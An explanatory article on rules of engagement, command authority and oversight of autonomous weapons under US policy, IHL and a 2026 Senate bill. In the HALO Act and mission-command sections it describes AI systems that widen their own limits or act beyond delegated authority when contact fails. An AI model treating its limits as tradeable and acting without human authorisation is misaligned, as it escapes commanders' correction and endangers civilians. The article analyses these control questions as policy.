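# Rules of engagement and command authority for AI-enabled weapons systems

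## Rules of engagement, command and AI-enabled weapons

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority stating when, where, against whom and how armed forces may use force. They pass down the chain of command from a government to the crew or soldier who fires. Armed forces wrote these rules for people, but the rules now also have to govern AI-enabled weapon systems, meaning weapons, or the software directing them, that use AI to find, select, recommend or attack targets. Some of these systems only advise a human operator, while others can pick a target and strike it without anyone intervening after launch.

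### What the rules are for

The Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter for American military lawyers, gives rules of engagement a political, an operational and a legal purpose. Politically, a government may forbid attacks on a lawful target or the use of a lawful weapon to influence world opinion or to keep a conflict from escalating. Operationally, a commander may withhold a weapon or tactic so that an opponent does not feel forced to shoot in self-defence. The legal purpose is to keep commanders within domestic and international law and, in many peace operations, within the mandate of a UN Security Council resolution.

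The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a common reference that any country can use, states that ROE may restrict targeting further than the law does but must never permit an attack that the law forbids. A commander may, for instance, ban every attack with foreseeable damage to civilian property, although the law allows some, or order troops to disable an objective they could lawfully destroy. Subordinate commanders may likewise tighten the rules they receive but not loosen them.

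Countries differ on what a commander may do when the rules of engagement don't cover a situation. Under the American standing rules of 2005, which the Operational Law Handbook reprints in part, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or reserved the authority to approve it. Cole and colleagues assume the opposite, that a commander without a rule on the matter has no authority beyond self-defence. Officers learn in training which convention applies, but a programmer has to choose one. Depending on that choice, the same written rules would produce opposite behaviour in situations they don't cover.

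### Self-defence, hostility and identification

Self-defence is the use of force against an actual or imminent attack. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against military forces or the people and property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent hostile act. Under the American rules, a unit commander has the right and the obligation to defend the unit, and rules written for a particular mission do not remove either.

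These definitions depend heavily on the word "imminent", which is deliberately left loose. According to the Operational Law Handbook, it does not necessarily mean immediate, and people at any level may judge whether a threat is imminent from the facts they know at the time. Cole and colleagues look for capability together with intention. They list possible signs, such as aiming a weapon, adopting an attack profile, illuminating a ship with radar or ignoring a warning, but add that no checklist can settle whether a threat is imminent.

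Allies also disagree on how far self-defence extends. GPPi (2017), a Berlin think tank, found that a very narrow reading can limit how soldiers respond to ambiguous or indirect threats. This reading is typical of European countries where the right rests on domestic law. Broader ROE on hostile acts and hostile intent could partly offset this limit, but in Afghanistan policy or tactical restrictions often made them unavailable. If a coalition used software with a single definition of hostile intent, it would presumably comply with some members' rules but breach others'.

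A second route to a lawful attack is based on membership in a hostile force. Once the appropriate authority declares a force hostile, troops may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act, unless those members are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness. A machine would need different abilities for each route. A sensor may be able to match a warship's radar signature, but that is a different sort of problem from working out whether a driver approaching a checkpoint means harm.

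Both routes require some assurance that the attacker has identified the target correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an American instruction on protecting civilians and civilian sites, defines positive identification by its methods. These include visual recognition, electronic support systems, and "friend or foe" equipment, which queries an aircraft or ship electronically and checks the reply. The definition contains no percentage or other threshold. Combatant commands, which are each responsible for a region or a function, set their own requirements, so the degree of certainty needed depends on the rules in force. The geographic commands also keep the no-strike list, a register of places protected from attack, such as hospitals and schools.

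The rules themselves are short. These four samples paraphrase entries in the menu that Cole and colleagues provide for drafters.

| Type of rule | Sample rule | What a person must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | Individuals may use force, up to deadly force, to defend themselves. | Is an attack under way or imminent? |
| Mission accomplishment | The force may use up to deadly force to accomplish its mission. | Does the mission need force here, and how much? |
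| Hostile forces | The force may attack declared hostile forces and other military objectives within a stated area. | Does this person or object belong to them, and has the person surrendered? |
| Identification | Personnel must identify a target by visual means. | Is the thing in view the intended target? |

A camera feed classified by software would probably fail the last rule, which requires visual identification, even though that rule looks the easiest to automate. "Visual" covers binoculars, telescopes and periscopes. The menu lists thermal imaging and electro-optical sensors elsewhere as separate means of identification, which a drafter can require singly or in combination. Unless the drafter had chosen the broader version, even a sharp picture would probably not satisfy the rule.

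### The law underneath

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties that matter most for targeting.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell military targets from civilian ones and to attack only military targets. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and combatants may not be attacked once they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

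*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law provides no formula for weighing one against the other. In self-defence, proportionality means instead that the nature, duration and scope of the force should not exceed what the threat requires.

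The rule of *precautions in attack* requires those who plan and carry out operations to take constant care to spare civilians. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Where circumstances permit, they must also give warning of attacks that may affect civilians.

ROE usually leave out most of the law of armed conflict. The Operational Law Handbook advises drafters not to restate it, except to stress a point that matters for a given operation, as American commanders did with cultural property in the 1991 Gulf War. The sample rule on hostile forces contains no exception for an army's medics or chaplains, but a note tells users to apply the rule in accordance with the law, which protects both. A machine given only the ROE therefore has incomplete instructions.

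Whether a machine could carry out these duties even with the full text is contested. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting IHL, holds that it could not. Its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* argues that all three duties require human judgement about the particular context, and that the people who plan, decide on or execute an attack cannot delegate the decision on its lawfulness to a machine process. The difficulty is greatest when an object becomes a military target only through its use, which must be judged from subtle cues, and when the target is a person, whose status can change moments before a strike. The paper is a legal position that supports the ICRC's campaign for a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. American policy is looser, calling for "appropriate levels of human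 judgment over the use of force" without requiring a person to approve each target.

### From political leaders to the unit that fires

In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, issues them. For a particular operation, the President or the Secretary approves measures that go to the combatant commander, who adds others within his or her own authority and sends the full set to a subordinate, often the commander of a joint task force. The subordinate adds more and distributes the rules to the units. The Operational Law Handbook gives the example of a task force commander who receives no restriction on artillery fire whose impact nobody can observe, and decides to impose one. Commanders who tighten rules the Secretary has approved must notify the Secretary.

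At the bottom of the chain, soldiers receive a pocket card with a short, unclassified summary of the rules. The card is an aid to memory and training. No one will have time to read it in a crisis, and the Operational Law Handbook says troops are expected to rely on principles they have already absorbed.

Rules of engagement operate alongside engagement authority, which is the power of a named person or post to approve an attack on a given kind of target. A senior commander can issue a rule but withhold the authority to activate it. The rule then has no effect until that commander gives specific approval, perhaps for a single case or a limited period.

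A commander who finds the rules unclear or too restrictive can also request a change. The request goes up the chain of command until it reaches someone with the authority to grant it or an intermediate headquarters rejects it. Cole and colleagues give the example of a fictional naval operation against smuggling, in which the commander on the scene requests one rule allowing deadly force against anyone using force to interfere with the mission and another allowing ships to enter a hostile state's territorial sea. The multinational commander grants the first but refuses the second because the UN Secretary-General has diplomatic action pending, a reason that a ship's sensors could not have detected. The commander on the scene then sends the ships an implementation message listing every rule in force, so crews need to keep only the latest message.

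### From decision aid to autonomous weapon

A machine's place in this chain depends on who selects the target. The usual reference for these distinctions is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, though a rewrite was ordered in June 2026 and is still pending.

Decision-support software, which may or may not use AI, gives information or recommendations to people, who decide. American staffs, for example, already use automated tools to estimate collateral damage. The tools help an analyst calculate how far a weapon's effects may reach, and a commander weighs the result. The directive does not define such software because it covers only weapons, and the ICRC also treats such software separately.

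A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense allows such a system to find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself to the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not, because an operator who tells a weapon to destroy any tank of that model leaves the selection to the weapon.

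Existing "fire and forget" homing missiles show how thin the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be. Some of these missiles lock on to a target only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous because crews use tactics that maximise the probability that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator selected. That probability depends on the crew and the surroundings. If a crew fired the same missile towards a crowded road, the missile would arguably be selecting the target itself.

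An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Directive 3000.09 treats *operator-supervised* systems as a subset in which a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, commonly work this way, firing without the operator's approval unless the operator cancels the engagement. Certain existing loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors find something matching a stored target profile, are autonomous weapons that can operate without such supervision. A weapon's classification also has administrative consequences, because many autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding.

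None of these definitions mentions AI. The ICRC counts a landmine as an autonomous weapon, though a simple one, because the victim sets it off and no operator chooses the victim. The American directive excludes mines. A sophisticated AI model that ranks a thousand targets for a human officer is not an autonomous weapon under either text. Autonomy and AI are separate properties, and ROE have to address both.

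The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use the autonomous weapons now in service against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. It also says these constraints are loosening.

### The reader the rules assume

The American standing rules tell commanders that ROE "can never substitute for their sound judgment". Training reflects this, as in an exercise described in the Operational Law Handbook in which soldiers run a checkpoint while role players approach calmly, become agitated and eventually open fire. The soldiers practise recognising when hostile intent appears, which no drafter of the rules could have specified in advance.

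The rules are also written for readers who will question them. Cole and colleagues write that commanders who find ROE unclear or insufficient must immediately seek clarification from higher authority. Their sample reply to the naval commander contains a mismatch that calls for this. Its opening paragraph authorises rule 20C, which permits deadly force to accomplish the mission, but the list of new rules below it gives 20D, the rule on interference that the commander had asked for. An officer would see that 20C was already in force, suspect a mistake and ask. Software might also catch the mismatch if its designers had built in the comparison and given it someone to ask, but a missile seeker that matches radar returns against a profile has neither.

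A soldier can also refuse, and in some circumstances has a legal duty to. With an autonomous weapon, any questioning or refusal has to happen before activation or through built-in controls. The person who activates it may not know which target it will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee.

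## How a commander delegates the use of force to a machine

Most of the judgement about an autonomous weapon system has to come before launch, so a commander delegates force to it by setting the terms on which it may strike. Those terms cover the kind of target, the area, the time and how much harm to civilians the commander will accept.

### From engagement authority to activation

Suppose a joint task force is planning an air strike and wants loitering munitions to destroy the radars around the target. One such munition is the Israeli Harpy NG, which can stay in the air for up to nine hours (Jensen, 2020, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*).

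The delegation starts with whoever holds the authority to engage enemy radars, which here is the task force commander unless a superior has withheld it. Commanders can pass on only the authority they have, and the terms of the weapon's approval limit them further. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires combatant commanders to use these weapons in line with their design, testing, certification and operator training. If a gun was exempt from senior review because it defends a ship under an operator's supervision, a commander would need specific approval to set it to search for and attack vehicles ashore.

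The task force commander then orders a subordinate to suppress the radars and states the limits, which the subordinate may tighten. Planners turn the limits into settings, such as a target profile, boundary coordinates and a cut-off time. An operator loads the settings and activates the weapon when the responsible officer gives the order.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects the targets, but engagement authority stays with the people who gave the order. The ICRC says that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, in reply to some proponents who describe autonomous weapons as making decisions. A semi-autonomous weapon involves much less delegation, because the operator has already picked the target, such as a particular radar, and the weapon only has to find and hit it.

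### Target, area, time and harm

An autonomous weapon's target set is usually a profile that its sensors can match, such as a radar signal, a shape, a heat pattern or a speed. The ICRC would allow only profiles of objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of an enemy submarine. But if enemy soldiers have taken over ordinary utility trucks, there is a high risk that a profile of those trucks will also match trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Even a correctly matched truck may no longer be a lawful target, since a requisitioned civilian vehicle is one only while the enemy is using it for military purposes.

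A weapon has more chances to make a mistake when it searches a larger area or searches for longer. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 civilian trucks an hour cross the area and the weapon mistakes one truck in a hundred for a target. The expected number of mistaken matches is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 in one hour and 1.8 over nine hours. If the traffic is fairly even, halving both the area and the time cuts the expected number to about a quarter. The same relationship holds for any weapon that searches for a type of target. A longer search also means that the facts the commander relied on get older.

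A limit on harm is much harder to set for a machine than a geographic boundary or a time limit. A commander can forbid strikes when the sensors detect people within a certain distance, but proportionality compares the expected harm with the military advantage, which changes during a battle. Destroying one radar may open a route for strike aircraft, while destroying an identical radar after the aircraft have gone home may achieve very little. A harm limit that was right for the first radar could therefore be too high for the second.

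The ICRC accepts that a commander may sometimes judge the military advantage of several strikes together, for example when loitering weapons attack radars as part of an assault on a whole air-defence system. Without such a connection, each strike needs its own justification. Commanders can avoid some of this difficulty by controlling harm indirectly, by choosing a smaller warhead, limiting the number of strikes, or using the weapon only where there are no civilians.

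### What ends the delegation

A time limit is the most dependable way to end the delegation because it needs no radio link. When it expires, the weapon returns, disarms itself or self-destructs. A 1907 convention already required submarine contact mines to become harmless when their user lost control of them. For autonomous weapons that the user cannot monitor and deactivate, the ICRC wants a mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with self-deactivation as a backup.

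Recall is an order to stop before the time runs out. Under IHL, attackers must, if feasible, call off or pause an attack once they can see that the target is unlawful or that civilians would suffer excessive harm. To meet that duty by recall, the commander needs a working link, a weapon that can still break off, and someone who notices the problem in time. If the weapon selects and strikes faster than a person can react, recall can prevent only later strikes.

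When a weapon loses communications, its commander can't recall it and it can't request instructions, so designers have to decide in advance what it does next. It could carry on under its existing authority, attack only targets that a person had already picked, or hold, which means not firing until a person has resolved the doubt or given new authority. Holding is the most cautious choice for civilians, but an enemy with a jammer could then cheaply stop a whole force from firing. A weapon that carries on is harder to stop by jamming, but nobody can stop it if something goes wrong.

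A changed situation is the most awkward case, because the weapon may still be within all its limits. A ceasefire may have begun, refugees may have entered the area, or a superior may have tightened the ROE. A ship's crew would read the new rules message and comply, but a munition already in the air keeps its launch settings unless someone can communicate with it. Commanders can allow for changes they foresee, but a short time limit is probably the best protection against those they don't.

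### The limits in Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for turning the weapon's functions on and off.

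The directive sets no maximum area or duration. A commander who intends a long search over a large area would still satisfy this provision, although the law and the ROE might prohibit such a delegation.

The 2023 text also has no separate rule for a lost link. It lists degraded communications among the causes of failure, alongside jamming, decoys and coding errors, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. Under the provision on ending engagements, a weapon that has lost contact, and so cannot obtain operator input, must end the engagement if it cannot stay within its limits. If it can stay within them, it can apparently go on selecting and attacking targets.

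The directive's definition of failure supports this reading. An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. Minimising failure means reducing such engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and the definition expressly rules out eliminating risk by never firing.

### The stricter terms of the HALO Act

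The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill known as the HALO Act, would put stricter terms into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Armed Services. Most of its design rules cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. Its rule for lost communications links applies to any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that is, or is part of, an unmanned platform, with or without AI.

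| Question | Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | U.S. Senate, HALO Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an attack? | Everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must take appropriate care. | A designated commander is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed. |
| Who may widen the limits? | The text has no express rule. | Only a person may, by explicit authorisation. |
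| What if the weapon cannot stay within its limits? | It stops or obtains operator input. | It stops until an operator and a commander have evaluated the problem. |
| What if the link fails? | The text has no separate rule. | An unmanned weapon may not select and attack targets that an authorised operator has not previously selected. |
| What records must exist? | Relevant personnel must be able to audit the technology and data sources. | Records must cover target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review. |

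The rule that a weapon may not widen its own limits matters most for software that can plan. Unlike a simple munition, which cannot change its limits, an AI system told to achieve a goal might treat them as one consideration among several. Under the bill, a designated commander would have to review any material expansion of the target set or area before the weapon used force based on it.

The bill may assign the review to the wrong officer. It defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with "operational or administrative command authority" over the weapon. Read literally, that could mean a four-star general far from the fighting. That general could accept responsibility for a class of engagements, but could hardly examine every request from thousands of drones. If the bill instead defined the commander by engagement authority, the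 reviewer would be better placed to judge.

The lost-link rule also may not require a person to choose each target. It bars a weapon that has lost contact from attacking individual targets, specific groups, or "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator has not previously selected. An operator might argue that choosing "enemy air-defence radars" before launch counts as selecting a class, so the loitering munitions in the earlier example could keep searching. If the sponsors want a person to have picked the particular radar, they need to change the wording.

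Another clause requires the designated commander to review actions that contravene the law or the ROE before the weapon takes them. No commander can authorise an unlawful attack, and the bill elsewhere prohibits uses of AI that violate the law of armed conflict. The clause presumably means that a weapon should stop when it detects a possible violation, but as drafted it could suggest that a commander's review would make the violation permissible.

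### Must a person assess each attack?

A disagreement about what IHL already requires underlies these rules. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires precautions in attack and places specific duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Jensen treats the duties in Article 57(2) as customary law that binds every state.

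The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements, partly because states and armed groups are abstract entities that apply the law through human decisions, and because some of the law's precautions expressly address the people who plan or decide on an attack. The ICRC treats each strike on a new target as a separate attack that began when a person activated the weapon, because a person can assess the strike only before activation. It compares this with landmines, where several treaty rules apply from the moment someone lays the mine, but acknowledges that states and lawyers disagree about when an attack begins.

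That advance assessment is manageable only if there are few possible strikes, which in the ICRC's view requires tight limits on target types, area, duration and number of strikes.

Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. He sees no legal reason to object to a weapon that could carry out that analysis at least as well as a person. He proposes the "best application possible" of the law as the standard, instead of the best application that humans can manage. He also relies on the views of states. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's General Counsel, said in 2019 that human control could be a useful means of applying the law but should not be an end in itself. The United Kingdom told a UN meeting that direct human involvement in every detailed action might be neither practical nor desirable. Greece and Germany, however, held that the law requires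 some human control over selecting and engaging targets.

These statements show that states had not agreed on a ban, but they don't establish that a machine may make the assessment. The drafting history also doesn't settle whether a machine can share the task, because the delegates were arguing about which people should bear the duty. Jensen recounts that the Swiss delegation and several others worried that the phrase "plan or decide" would burden junior officers with their superiors' responsibilities. Most delegations wanted one provision that covered everyone, including subordinate officers in close combat. This is good evidence that Article 57 applies to the senior officer who orders an autonomous weapon into battle.

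Jensen's case also depends on someone showing that autonomous systems can do the analysis effectively. He writes that they may do so in the future, and quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian's objection that a learning system needs precisely labelled examples, while the legal terms are vague. The vagueness may be deliberate, so that people can apply the terms to new circumstances and argue about the result afterwards. It is difficult to see who could reliably label examples of "excessive" harm.

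The ICRC's position and Jensen's could both permit the same attack by a weapon that targets military radars in an empty area. They differ on trucks, buildings and people. The ICRC would limit the delegation to what a commander could fully assess, and would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Under Jensen's approach, a commander could delegate more to a machine as it proved more capable.

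The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is a reason to prefer the narrower delegation, because even a very capable weapon may not receive news of a ceasefire or a new intelligence report unless someone can communicate with it. The law requires only feasible precautions, but the ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot by itself excuse a missing precaution, even if nobody could reach the weapon to call off the attack. If another available weapon would have allowed a person to intervene and reduce civilian harm, the attacker may have had to use that one.

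### Command without continuous control

Much of the policy debate has used the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) find that definitions of the phrase tend to share four elements: operators with training and adequate information, a way for them to intervene in time, a reliable and predictable system, and a framework for accountability. They consider meaningful human control too restrictive for combat, where an enemy will attack the radio links and waiting for a person may lose the advantage of speed.

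Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" instead, based on a military practice called mission command. A commander states the purpose of the operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve that result. The practice grew out of the nineteenth-century Prussian army, and many Western forces say they follow it today. The proposal would give a machine the same kind of delegated authority, within limits that designers and commanders set.

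A machine is only partly comparable to a human subordinate. In a table of mission-command principles, the authors mark mutual trust as inapplicable to machines, and shared understanding, commander's intent and initiative as only partly applicable. They write that a commander may have confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot have confidence in the commander.

Their own fictional example shows what can go wrong. An unarmed robotic vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, and the commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. Slowing down to raise less dust adds 2–3%, within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle's request for approval fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour later, and the authors present the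 episode as good mission command.

That behaviour is probably right for an ambulance. In a weapon, it would increase the machine's authority when contact was lost and nobody could correct it. The HALO Act would require the opposite. If armed forces adopt mission command for machines, they will need to separate the limits a machine may trade off, such as speed or route, from limits on force, which it must not trade off.

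*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) used the term earlier and proposed a more formal kind of delegation, the *advance control directive*. It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. A commander would likewise authorise a system's future actions while there was still time to deliberate.

The process begins in simulation. Fast engagements run slowly enough for people to examine each choice, while a long undersea patrol runs faster so that they don't lose concentration. Commanders, lawyers, engineers and operational experts then settle which actions the system may take and what triggers them. The resulting document describes:

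- the system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and the conditions in which it may operate
- the authorised missions and their parameters, with the legal obligations that apply
- the commander's goals and risk preferences
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander answers for
- safety procedures, recovery of damaged equipment, and records for review after the mission

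Once deployed, the system compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the actions the directive authorises for those scenarios. It records its actions and sends the record to the commander when contact resumes. The officer who signs the directive needs detailed knowledge of the system. More senior leaders need to understand the main decision points, and Devitt suggests the higher commander should accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

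The two proposals differ mainly in how much they leave to the machine. Devitt's directive is closer to a contract that lists permitted actions, whereas Hepworth and colleagues would let a machine interpret its commander's intent. A list is easier to inspect and test, but it will miss situations that nobody imagined. Devitt acknowledges this problem in the medical model, where much evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to produce the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations cover enough of the possibilities. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt answers that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that commanders can restrict it to a smaller set of functions. This argument is reasonable for short, narrow directives but much weaker for directives meant to cover a whole campaign.

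### Command responsibility when a machine errs

A commander can be criminally liable in two ways. Commanders are directly liable if they knowingly order an attack on civilians, whatever weapon is used. Under *command responsibility*, they are also liable for crimes by their subordinates that they culpably failed to stop or punish.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, gives a standard version of command responsibility. A commander is criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under his or her effective command and control if two conditions are met. First, the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing crimes or about to do so. Second, the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.

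The doctrine of command responsibility presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, which a machine cannot do. If a loitering munition misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher, civilians may die even though no subordinate had criminal intent. The commander might still be directly liable for deciding to launch, but the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and a commander who honestly believed the weapon would find only launchers could have a defense.

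Each of the other elements is also hard to apply. A commander may know that the weapon makes one mistake in a hundred strikes without knowing that a particular strike will be a mistake. The commander's control is doubtful after the link fails, although the commander chose to launch a weapon that might lose its link. Punishment has no direct equivalent for a machine, and the nearest substitutes are grounding the weapon, investigating the fault and warning other units. If the fault is in a contractor's code, the people who wrote it are probably outside the commander's authority.

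Devitt extends "command responsibility" to include moral responsibility and sets three conditions for it. Commanders need freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances, and the ability to act as they intend. Officers do not meet these conditions if they approve a directive based on partial or slanted information, or if they succumb to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Devitt warns that a sound and rational soldier can end up as a "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for a system they had little power to influence.

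This is a risk for the HALO Act's designated commander. Naming an officer makes it clearer whom to question and gives that officer a reason to insist on good information. But it does not give the officer the knowledge or control that a criminal conviction would require, and an American statute cannot change the elements of an international crime.

Hepworth and colleagues are less worried about a gap. They point out that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment, and they would assess accountability at the level of the military unit. The first point is persuasive, since investigators will always find people who approved, bought, configured and launched the weapon. But criminal courts convict individuals, and when knowledge is scattered across a unit, there may be no single person who knew enough to be convicted. The state remains responsible under international law for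 violations by its armed forces, even if no officer is guilty of a crime.

### What the logs must hold

Without good records, an investigator could not tell an unforeseeable malfunction from a reckless launch, though even good records would leave some gaps. As a starting point, the U.S. Senate bill would require records of target selection data, decision logic and the actions of operators, including the designated commander. The elements of command responsibility suggest what else to record.

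To establish authority, the log must record the order, who issued it, and the exact limits on targets, area, time and harm, along with every later change and who authorised it. Without this record, nobody could show whether the weapon exceeded its limits or a person had set them too broadly.

Most evidence of what the commander knew will be outside the weapon. Staff would have to keep the test results, known error rates, warnings about weather or terrain, and reports of earlier incidents that the commander received before launch. A record of what the commander was not shown could matter just as much, given Devitt's point about partial information.

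The weapon itself should record its position, link status, software version, sensor data and the match with the target profile. It should also record the recall orders it received and the possible targets it rejected, because a history of near misses may reveal a fault before anyone dies. "Decision logic" is harder to preserve if the weapon uses a neural network, because the network's calculations are not a list of reasons. Keeping the inputs and the exact version of the model would at least let engineers rerun the engagement.

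Devitt's arrangement, in which the system provides its records once contact is restored, suits a drone or submarine that comes back. But a loitering munition usually destroys itself in the strike, and if it was out of contact at the time, its records are lost. Commanders could reduce the loss by having the munition transmit data until the link fails, or by sending another aircraft to observe. Where neither is possible, the missing evidence is another reason to set a smaller area and a shorter time limit.

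Finally, the records must show what people did after a strike. A commander who responds to a mistaken strike by grounding the weapon and ordering an inquiry is in a very different position from one who launches the next weapon with the same settings.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States may soon add a headquarters to this chain. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

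*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, if it does not, the secretary could delegate the authorities already available.

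The approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with the joint force and industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned capabilities. This suggests that the headquarters would mainly develop and supply forces. If so, a regional combatant commander would probably still issue the ROE and hold or delegate engagement authority, and would receive drone units much like ships or aircraft. But the mission also includes delivering "persistent combat power", which could give the headquarters a more direct role in operations.

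Special Operations Command is a partial precedent. It is a combatant command, but the Department of Defense gives it the same duties as the military departments for designing autonomous weapons, training operators and arranging legal reviews. The "service-like authorities" that Hegseth wants for the new command would presumably bring similar duties. One officer could then decide how a weapon behaves after losing its communications link, and an officer in a different command could send it into battle. Either officer might be the designated commander under the HALO Act, because its definition counts administrative as well as operational authority.

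## Turning rules of engagement into limits software can enforce

Software can enforce a rule of engagement only after someone has turned the rule into a test that the software can run before the weapon acts. A ban on firing near hospitals, for example, becomes a list of hospital coordinates, a minimum distance and an instruction to block any shot that would land closer than that. Some rules keep almost all of their meaning when converted this way, but others lose much of it.

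### The case for using rules of engagement

In *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a post for West Point's Lieber Institute, Tobias Vestner proposes that armed forces regulate military AI through rules of engagement (ROE). He argues that regulation needs to be specific, because a weapon that selects targets needs different limits from software that manages medical care. ROE can set limits for each system and mission, and he thinks they could include ethical limits too.

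Under his proposal, ROE could confine a system to a geographic zone or a list of tasks and set time checks. They could also state whether an operator must control the system directly, share control with it, or supervise it. Other rules would specify which unexpected events the system must flag, when the operator must tell a superior, and when a commander must seek legal advice. If an algorithm developed new features through learning, the rules could call for another legal review.

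Basing software limits on rules of engagement (ROE) is attractive in practice because officers already know how to write, issue and amend these rules. But armed forces often keep their ROE secret, so outsiders would struggle to check the limits. Vestner presents ROE as a complement to international law, which partly addresses this concern.

Most of his examples are instructions to people, though. An operator told to report unexpected events can judge what is unexpected, but a programmer has to define the term, and the proposal does not provide a definition.

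### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues worked on turning rules of engagement into software limits, with funding from the U.S. Army Research Office. Their "ethical governor" is software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. It is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe bounds.

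The governor lets a lethal action through only if it satisfies every constraint. Otherwise, it replaces the action with a null response, meaning no lethal action. Nobody has to list the permitted actions in advance, because the software tests each proposed action as it comes up.

The constraints are either prohibitions, which come from the law of war or the ROE, or obligations, which come from the ROE. Each has a plain-language description, a note of its origin, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical condition. For example, the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies if the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

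The test runs in this order:

1. Perception software labels the target and attaches a certainty score. The score must reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, map data and mission orders into true statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone".
3. It checks every active prohibition. If any prohibition's condition is true, it blocks the attack.
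4. It checks the obligations. At least one must apply, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged."
5. It searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination with acceptable collateral damage.

The fourth step makes the governor stricter than most ROE, which say that a force *may* attack, because permission alone would never release a weapon. To make the weapon usable, a programmer would have to rewrite "may" as "must", which would remove a commander's discretion to hold back.

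The fifth step uses a table that gives the highest permissible level of collateral damage for the target's military necessity, which someone rates from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 allows no damage, 2 allows low damage, 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and 5 allows high damage. Arkin's team made up these values for the demonstration. The people who rate the target and fill in the table have already made the proportionality judgement, and the software only looks up the result.

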